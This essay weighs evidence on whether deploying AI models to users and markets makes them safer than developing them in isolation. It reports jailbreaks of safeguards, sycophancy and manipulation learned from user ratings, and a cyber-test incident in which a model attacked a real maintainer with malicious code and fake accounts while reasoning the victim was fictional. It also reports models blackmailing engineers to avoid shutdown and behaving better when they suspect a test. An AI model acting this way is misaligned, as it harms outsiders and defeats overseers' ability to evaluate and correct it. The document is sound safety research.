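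During the 19 days, Anthropic developed a better safeguard, a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. After access returned, users doing ordinary programming had more harmless requests blocked. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily someone could discover it. Such a scale might have settled the June dispute faster, because the two sides disagreed mainly about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models.

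### From a short preview to a standing division

On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT‑5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told officials who was taking part, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for review 30 days before release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. OpenAI agreed to the preview as a short-term step but objected to making the arrangement permanent, saying this would keep the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders.

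OpenAI wanted to learn from the GPT-5.6 preview whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether honest users could still do their work. Before the public release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took only hours to find jailbreaks that unlocked a broad range of cyberattack skills. OpenAI said it dealt with them before releasing the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Soon afterwards, Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reported that several people who used the model for regular work had seen it delete files without permission. An OpenAI employee replied that such incidents were very rare and came from unsafe configurations.

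Anthropic has kept the split between Fable and Mythos after the end of the emergency. On 6 October it launched an expanded programme that security teams can apply to join. The programme has three levels of access, and Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Security professionals who qualify can use Mythos 5.1, and new models as they are released, with classifiers that block less of their work.

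This differs from GPT-2's staged release, which ended with the public release of the full model. A hospital's security team may get Mythos this year, but the arrangement doesn't imply that the public will get it next year. Access depends on who someone is and what they want to do with the model, much as it does for dangerous chemicals.

### A market for machines

A developer can also limit what an AI may do after release. People already use AI agents as assistants, and those agents may soon negotiate and buy things for their users. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a paper by seven Google DeepMind researchers, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another.

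They classify such economies by whether somebody designed them or they grew by accident as people adopted agents. They also classify them by permeability, meaning how easily events inside the economy affect the human economy and vice versa.

| | Nearly sealed | Freely connected |
|---|---|---|
| By design | A test market with its own currency | A planned market where agents also deal with ordinary businesses |
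| By accident | Agents trade mostly with one another because dealing with people is impractical | Agents simply take part in the human economy |

A nearly sealed market could help AI assistants settle conflicts between their users. Suppose two people's assistants are trying to book the same hotel room on the same night. One gives way, and the other pays it in a currency that only agents use. The assistant that gave way can later spend that money on something its user cares about more. The designers could give every user the same starting amount so that rich people couldn't outbid everyone else. The market still wouldn't be completely fair, because more capable assistants negotiate better deals.

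Separation would also contain failures. In 2010, automated trading programs appear to have set off a "flash crash", a severe fall in the stock market that happened faster than people could react. If the hotel-booking agents caused a similar crash in their own currency, their users would lose credits but not savings. Fraud between agents would also stay inside the test economy, where researchers could study it.

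But agents in a perfectly sealed market could not book a real room, and Tomašev and colleagues call a fully impermeable sandbox "useless". Agents need some way to exchange their currency for computing power, goods or ordinary money. Designers could cap these exchanges and have people oversee them. A daily cap of $10,000, for example, would limit how much panicking agents could pull out of the market.

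Losses could still reach the wider economy by other routes. A company that had borrowed against a large holding of agent currency might go bankrupt in a crash without exchanging any of it for ordinary money. The protection also shrinks as the market grows. If most hotels took bookings only through agents, a crash would strand travellers even if no ordinary money crossed the boundary.

Researchers already run small closed economies. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating. Without being told to trade, they produced things of value, exchanged resources, gave one another temporary support and bargained over access to opportunities. A closed test can therefore reveal behaviour that its designers did not program. It provides much weaker evidence of how the same agents would treat human customers, who have real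 money and are easier to fool.

#### Why the seal leaks

Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless something changes, a vast and probably permeable agent economy will emerge by accident, because no single company or government controls how permeable it is.

An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to keep a market sealed. Ten companies run agents in a sealed market. A company that connects its agents to outside suppliers gains 5, but its connection adds 1 to the expected crash losses of each of the ten companies, including itself. Each company is therefore 4 better off if it connects, whatever the others do. If all ten connect, each gains 5 but has expected losses of 10, so all are worse off than if the market had stayed sealed, and no company can keep it sealed alone.

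Sealed testing can put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors don't have to do it, so the remedy is a rule that binds everyone. Tomašev and colleagues think regulators may require sealed testing in high-risk sectors and leave the rest open. Limited release has the same weakness. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The government's interventions in June reached both companies but did not bind developers in other countries. By early July, the Chinese security company 360 had announced a tool it considered equal to Mythos, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

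### What selected users can and cannot find

Skilled testers are very good at finding what they look for, and in both the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases, expert outsiders found the jailbreaks that worried people most. Governments and private organisations had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its launch, but the jailbreak that prompted the June order still came from Amazon, whose cloud business was one of Glasswing's original partners.

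Such testers are few and do similar work, so they are less likely to find rare, mundane faults. The reports of deleted files came from people using GPT-5.6 for their regular jobs. Those reports don't prove that the preview missed the fault, since METR, a non-profit organisation that tests models, had already caught GPT-5.6 cheating unusually often. But a 13-day preview is too short to reveal problems that develop slowly, such as users becoming dependent on the model.

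Releasing Fable and Mythos as a pair partly solves this problem. Millions of people can find ordinary faults in the model they share, while only the dangerous ability stays restricted. But the public learns little about how the model behaves with fewer safeguards, and one sufficiently broad jailbreak would give Fable users much of what Anthropic reserves for Mythos users. Anthropic thinks people will probably discover such jailbreaks eventually.

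A lack of misuse during a restricted release can also mislead. OpenAI saw little misuse of GPT-2 while most people had only its smaller versions, but that didn't show what they would do with the largest. This mattered little in the end because GPT-2 was weak. With a model like Mythos, a developer that waited for misuse to appear would be waiting for a serious cyberattack. But the absence of an attack among 200 carefully chosen organisations is to be expected whether or not the model is safe for the public.

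### Who gets the head start, and who uses it

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Many of the original partners were among the world's richest companies, and Google, one of them, makes competing models.

Starting with large organisations makes sense because each grant of access protected many people. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a small company that runs its own servers gets no direct help from a model it cannot use. Price is another barrier. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost four to five times as much per unit of text as GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model that OpenAI announced in June.

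Some critics suspect that withholding a model is good advertising. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likened Anthropic's launch to OpenAI's promotion of GPT-2, and VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was more of a marketing campaign. Mozilla's 271 repairs are strong evidence that the model's ability was real. Even so, the suspicion is a good reason to judge limited releases by what people repaired during them rather than by how alarming the model sounded.

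By that test, money for repairs may now be worth more than further months of restriction. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners can use the credits to write repairs as well as find flaws, so the imbalance is smaller than it looks, but a volunteer still has to review, test and publish each repair. In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them. Five months later, it had still reported far more flaws than had been repaired.

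## Evidence on whether contact with users and markets makes systems safer

Mozilla's repairs show that people with access to a model can use it to make other software safer. Critics of isolation also claim that contact with people makes the model itself safer. The evidence on this comes from one large public failure, a few experiments and several incidents in the summer of 2026. Contact looks harmful in some cases and useful in others, depending largely on what the developer did with it.

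### An update that people liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This sycophancy was a safety problem because many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an early assessment of why its April update made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, and their weights shape what the model learns. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believed that the ratings and some other changes had together weakened its main reward signal,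 which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It reported no experiment that removed only the ratings.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good before release, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

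The release began on a Thursday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users therefore helped to cause the fault, approved it in a trial and then helped to expose it. Only their role in exposing it supports the case for contact, and OpenAI might have found the fault without them if it had listened to its own testers. But those testers had only a vague impression that something was wrong, while the public's reaction confirmed the fault within three days.

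OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone whom a chatbot encourages to quit a job may be delighted that day and regret it a month later, but a thumbs-up records only the first reaction. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. It also planned trials with volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback, which would increase contact with users and make it more informative.

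### Training on approval

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode can't show the effect of ratings alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied that effect on a small scale in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

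The researchers picked four situations in which they expected trouble. In one, a user confided in a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. In another, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The other two involved advice about a risky action and questions about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapist encouraged the drug use, and the booking assistant claimed that it had made the booking or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

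Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and gave harmful encouragement mainly to them. At that share, an inspector who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

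The manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests could not reliably detect the manipulation. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores but did little to stop the manipulation. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though in some cases it led to subtler manipulation.

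Williams and colleagues used a small model and simulated users, and they called their setting with risky actions unrealistic. But their argument depends only on a few real users rewarding harmful answers, and the GPT-4o episode suggests that such users exist.

#### Winning customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for an audience. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people with different biographies read two competing messages, and each chose one. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the audience would think.

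They then had each trained model compete against its untrained original, using products, candidates and stories that had not appeared in training. A model that had learned nothing useful would win half the contests. GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of misconduct. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Setting | Model | Contests won after training | Share of messages with misconduct, before and after |
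|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouraging harm: 1.6% to 1.9% |
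| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouraging harm: 1.0% to 1.4% |

El and Zou's headline figures sound more dramatic: a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The rises in misconduct are relative to a low starting point, so the 14% rise is about three extra misleading pitches per thousand. The first two pairs also combine results from separate experiments. The sales and deception figures come from different training methods, and the vote and disinformation figures come from different models.

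Even so, misconduct rose in nine of the ten comparisons in the table, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In the tenth, Llama won more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation. Qwen became more deceptive in sales but won hardly any more customers, so competition didn't always reward deception.

El and Zou also had people compare 925 pairs of product descriptions. People preferred the trained Llama's version 56% of the time, so the gain in sales wasn't just a quirk of the simulated customers. But the simulated customers never received the product, whereas real ones can return it, write a bad review or sue. These remedies work best against lies that people can detect. One trained model invented the material of a watch case, which a buyer would probably notice. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, which few readers would check.

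Both experiments are evidence against training models to win approval, but weaker evidence for isolation, because neither used real customers' reactions in training. A laboratory with no users could create the same faults with simulated users or hired raters, so it would also have to avoid rewarding models for winning approval.

### Faults that appeared on the real internet

The best recent evidence that contact with users and markets makes systems safer comes from models that were connected to the real world but had no customers. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a cybersecurity challenge in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It gave them access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10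 of 122 runs, which were spread across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributed nine such runs, out of 43, to Claude Mythos 5.

In the worst of them, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

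Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. The researchers replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet, and added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

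Mythos 5 often gave circular reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. For example, it reasoned that no responsible exercise would send it to attack a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reasoning, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model continue, and called this motivated reasoning. Williams and colleagues had used the same term in 2024 for models whose written reasoning began to justify whatever training had rewarded.

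AISI then wrote 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was a fluke. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rates were 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among three later Anthropic models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 never attempted it.

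Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder incidents on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

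#### How much the connection contributed

These incidents support a limited version of the engineering argument for contact. A real connection revealed a serious fault, and AISI built its 100 scenarios only afterwards. The connection was most valuable for showing the researchers what to test, because once they knew what to look for, they could reproduce the fault in a simulator with no internet access.

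Customers contributed nothing to these discoveries. AISI's own staff noticed the data transfers. The public had access to the same underlying model through Claude Fable 5, but that product's safeguards made the behaviour unlikely to appear in ordinary use, so even millions of users might have had little chance to find it.

Monitored use inside a company can provide some of the same information. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing Mythos Preview's behaviour before giving its staff broad use of the model as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that review, in monitored internal use. In-house use was also enough to reveal the problem with OpenAI's long-running model.

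A developer that connects a model to the outside world learns from its failures only if someone looks for them, and even a large search can miss serious ones. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. It did not find a fourth case, which dated from January, until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million records, which found no other case as serious.

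### When a model recognises the test

A laboratory could try to avoid all this by building better simulations, but models can show test awareness, meaning that a model recognises, or states in its output, that it is being tested. Such a model may behave well in the simulation and worse in real use.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of its test runs. It misbehaves at a rate v when it suspects a test and at a rate u when it doesn't. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

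m = s × v + (1 − s) × u

Suppose, as an invented example, that u is 30% and v is zero. If the model suspects a test in 10% of runs, the measured rate is 27%. If an otherwise identical successor suspects a test in 90% of runs, the measured rate falls to 3%. The developer would report a ninefold improvement, but the successor would behave just as badly in real use, where it would rarely suspect a test.

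AISI could not rule out that the newer Anthropic models behaved better because they suspected a test. They attacked much less than Mythos 5, but their written reasoning also mentioned far more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they reliably act as intended). Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore declined to credit the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains it. Upstox reported that Anthropic had earlier found a moderate effect of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally behaved better when it suspected a test. Anthropic thought it could still detect important problems in that model, partly because it had also watched the model in pilot deployments.

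A model that suspects its surroundings are fake may also behave worse than it would if it thought they were real. In that case, v is higher than u and the test exaggerates the danger. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its own actions as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% attack rate might overstate how often it would attack in real use. But the attacks still broke its instructions, and Mythos 5 had attacked a real person while calling that person simulated.

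Models also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of the internal traffic it examined. They therefore recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has said that nothing is real.

Researchers can partly get around test awareness, for example by starting a model partway through an act of sabotage and seeing whether it continues. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of research in the models it tested this way, but Mythos Preview actively continued a sabotage attempt 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. AISI added that growing test awareness limited these results too.

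To tell whether a model knows it is being tested, researchers mostly read its written reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He gave this as one reason to inspect models' internal activity directly. Such inspection would help a closed laboratory most, because it has less real-world use to compare with its tests.

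### The same incidents as a case for isolation

The model in AISI's incident could not have harmed anyone without internet access. AISI had deliberately left the connection open, as was then its normal practice, but has since stopped doing so. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in a safety experiment. AISI concluded that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

In Anthropic's four earlier incidents, too, the danger came from failed isolation. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the system and the connection was live. Anthropic later examined recent internal tests of unreleased models and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox, the walled-off test environment, to reach outside resources it wasn't supposed to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported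 that models had used configuration mistakes, though none of these led to a breach of outside systems. The company also installed an automatic monitor that can block an escape before it happens and alert a person.

Isolation works reasonably well as containment if people set it up correctly. But a disconnected test needs a fake internet, and newer models often recognize fakes. The more completely a developer seals a test, the harder it may be to make the test convincing. Anthropic accepted this drawback when it suspended live access in October, and it was probably right to do so after models had acted against real systems. However, it will learn less from those tests about how Claude behaves when the consequences are real.

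The most sensible compromise is to isolate a model until its abilities have been tested, then give it real work with close monitoring, few permissions and someone able to stop it. OpenAI took a similar approach with its long-running model.

### Teaching good conduct without users

The evidence so far concerns how developers find faults. Goertzel and others went further and claimed that an AI needs contact with people to acquire good values at all. Anthropic has since taught Claude better conduct with almost no such contact.

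*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) began with the finding that the Claude 4 models of 2025 sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the safety training had a gap, because nearly all of it consisted of conversations, while the dilemmas had the models working as agents with tools. They thought that, without suitable training, the models fell back on patterns from the text they had first learned from, including science fiction about rogue AI.

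Training a model on thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, with examples of an AI behaving well, reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

In a very different set of examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these examples worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out this step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

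In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In all these experiments, Claude or another language model wrote the training material, and no member of the public rated any of it.

This is evidence against the strong version of the developmental argument, because conduct can improve a great deal without social contact. A weaker version could still be true, since people wrote the constitution and the models had learned from vast amounts of human text before this training began. Kutasov and colleagues also did not compare their method with teaching by a large and varied group of people, so such teaching might still work better.

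They also found that training on dilemmas that resembled the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misconduct in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this sort of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the dilemmas, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on the advice examples produced better results in the separate audits, which suggests that the model had learned something more general.

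It is uncertain how well alignment training generalizes. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Anthropic had been using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* before it released Mythos 5, but the model still attacked a stranger's project during a long technical task. When the researchers stopped to ask, it could often explain why the attack was wrong. Kutasov and colleagues had found much the same gap in Claude 4 between what the model said in conversation and what it did while working.

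Contact with society could help close this gap by showing developers which situations their training has missed. They could then privately write lessons for those situations. To do this, they need to know how the model behaved in real use, but not whether anyone liked it.

### Watching people use a system, and training it to please them

The conflicting results make more sense if one distinguishes between observing a system at work to look for harm and rewarding it for pleasing users. Observation exposed the sycophancy in GPT-4o and the misconduct of Mythos 5. Rewarding systems for user approval probably contributed to the sycophancy, and it produced manipulation in the experiments by Williams and colleagues and by El and Zou.

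A developer can observe how people use a model without training it on their approval, and vice versa. For example, it could release a model and read the complaints but never train on ratings, or it could train on simulated approval in isolation. The argument for iterative deployment depends on observation, while the complaint that commercial pressure distorts research is mostly about reward, so both can be right.

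The separation is harder to maintain in practice, because a company that needs to keep its customers will always be tempted to treat their satisfaction as proof of quality. If it tries ten versions of a model on its users and releases the one they like best, it has selected for pleasing people, even if it never trained on their ratings. OpenAI did this to a small extent in April 2025, when it gave more weight to a favourable trial than to its testers' doubts.

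Attempts to correct faults can also fail. In one case, training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the score but did not fix the wider problem. Observing a failure makes a system safer only when the developer finds out why it happened, or at least tests the fix in situations unlike the one where the failure occurred.

A laboratory without customers would probably reward its models mainly for passing automatic checks, such as whether they completed a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that such rewards caused Mythos 5's motivated reasoning, because training may have favoured models that reached whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They call their evidence indirect because they couldn't see how Anthropic had trained the model. If they are right, a laboratory that left the market would remove its models' incentive to flatter people, but they would still have an incentive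 to finish tasks at someone else's expense.

### The missing comparison

Nobody has published a comparison of otherwise similar models built with and without contact with society, and the models available to compare differ in too many other ways. Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, for example, differ in their training, their abilities and how readily they recognise a test, so we can learn almost nothing from the gap between them about whether having customers helps.

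A fair experiment would start with several copies of one pretrained model and give each the same computing power and the same number of safety staff. Some copies would be released to the public, and their developers would correct the faults people reported. Others would stay in-house, where hired testers would examine them and staff would use them for monitored work. A third group would be released and also trained on users' ratings, to separate the effect of being watched from the effect of being rewarded for approval. Outsiders would then test every copy in situations that none of the developers had seen.

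An experiment to test this would need several copies of the model in each group, because two models can turn out differently by chance even when their developers treat them alike. Testers would also need roughly 2,300 runs per group to distinguish reliably between misconduct rates of 1% and 2%. The experiment is practical for small models, but the result might not apply to the largest ones, which show the dangerous behaviour.

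OpenAI did not say what share of the people who used the sycophantic GPT-4o complained about it, enjoyed it, or took its bad advice. Without these figures, nobody can say how often users report a fault that flatters them. The GPT-4o fault was obvious enough for the public to expose it in three days. A model that manipulated only 2% of its users, as in the 2024 experiment, might go unnoticed for much longer, since the users best placed to report the manipulation would be the same ones the model had learned to please.

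## Evidence on whether staying out of the market slows a developer

A developer without customers gives up revenue, the data people create by using a product, and one way of learning what its models do badly. Even customers who never notice a chatbot's faults bring in revenue. In 2026 that revenue was large enough, and so much of it went on computing power, that it changed the competition a developer without customers faces. Money can make up for some of these losses much more easily than for others.

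### What customers pay for

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. Its computing expenses nearly quadrupled over the same period, from $2.3 billion to $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's annualized sales at $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in August. The gap is partly due to accounting, because when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share.

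Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. SSI raised a little over $7 billion in its first two years.

This comparison is unfair to SSI because, as Sutskever argued, its rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, and that research had a larger share the year before. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates about $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for customers, so about 60% went to research and training. Both estimates are rough because they rest partly on press reports of internal figures.

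They are still good enough to test Sutskever's reasoning. Suppose a rival has ten times SSI's computing power, uses half of it to serve customers and divides the rest equally among four lines of research. Each line gets 25% more than SSI could put behind a single idea. SSI could put more behind its idea only if the rival used more than 60% for customers or divided its research among more than five lines. If Anthropic still kept between half and 60% of its computing for research in late 2026, that share cost $5 billion to $6 billion a quarter. SSI's $7 billion would have covered about four months of it.

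Customers also pay for more computing power than they use. Epoch AI estimates that in the last five months of 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, the company took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on computing power to serve customers, though it also had staff and other costs. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing power. Over a year or two, a company with paying customers ends up with more computing power for research because it can buy more, although customers and researchers compete for the same machines from hour to hour. A source told Axios, for *AI's compute wars* (2026), that Anthropic schedules its training around peak hours to save money.

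Commercial developers also depend on investors' money. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. Revenue therefore covered less than 40% of OpenAI's costs. Anthropic has needed less from investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) points out that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. Its share offering in November raised about $81 billion more, according to the Associated Press.

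Investors gave Anthropic that money while its sales were growing faster than almost any company's ever had, so its case doesn't show that a laboratory without products could raise similar sums. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power, but this may be true only of companies with sales. Investors have put billions into SSI, which has nothing to sell, but nobody has yet put a hundred billion into such a laboratory.

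Large computing bills also make it very difficult for a developer to stop selling for a few years while it works on something harder. Anthropic has signed contracts for about $630 billion of computing, and according to Tully it cannot cancel 70% of this by value.

### Patrons

Some developers get their money from a parent company's other businesses, so they are a useful test of whether a rich patron can replace customers. Epoch AI estimated the computing power of five developers at the end of 2025, in equivalents of NVIDIA's H100 chip.

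| Developer | Estimated computing power (millions of H100s) | Likely range | Main source of money at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Sales and investors |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Sales and investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly investors |

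Meta funds its laboratory mainly from advertising, and the estimated range of its computing power overlaps heavily with Anthropic's. xAI sold less than $1 billion a year before SpaceX bought it, yet it had about a third as much computing power as OpenAI. So a patron can fund chips on the same scale as customers can. But chips have not been enough to give Meta or xAI the best public models. Both companies also offered chatbots to the public, so while their record is evidence about the effect of funding, it is little help in judging how a lack of user feedback affects a developer.

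A patron also has to keep paying more. OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. A government could afford that, as could a few technology companies, but most billionaires could not.

Following the leading AI companies costs far less than working at the frontier. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spend about a tenth as much on computing as OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. At all three companies, the final training of a model accounts for only a small share of the research budget, and most of the rest goes on experiments. A company at the frontier has to run many experiments because nobody knows yet which ideas work, while a follower can wait for the results. A closed project could therefore save money by staying a little behind, but SSI can't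 save much this way because it hopes to find something its rivals have missed.

The best-known developer with a patron is DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, so it had little need to sell anything at first. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasoned almost as well as OpenAI's o1, which had appeared a few months earlier. DeepSeek is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a developer needs sales revenue to get close to the frontier. But it is weak evidence against the other objections to isolation, because it published its weights and methods, learned from other people's research and gave the public a chatbot that millions used.

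Customers can also push a developer towards the quicker option. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have done a larger training run but probably chose not to because of market pressure. If so, this is a small example of what Sutskever complained about. OpenAI did not obviously lose its position as a result, and Epoch AI expected it to return to larger training runs once it had learned how to use them well.

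### Cut off from suppliers

The United States restricts Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. This isolates them from suppliers rather than customers, so they aren't a natural experiment in staying out of the market. Moonshot, a Beijing laboratory, can't freely buy the best chips, but it has customers and publishes its models' weights. SSI, which has no customers, can order whatever NVIDIA will sell it.

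The restrictions do show how much computing power matters. Moonshot has used NVIDIA chips in data centres outside China. According to The Business Times (November 2026), which cited unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses those chips entirely. This is the company's own forecast, and no one can check it yet. It suggests that losing its chips would slow a laboratory badly, but an isolated project faces that danger only if its patron runs out of money or its supplier stops selling to it.

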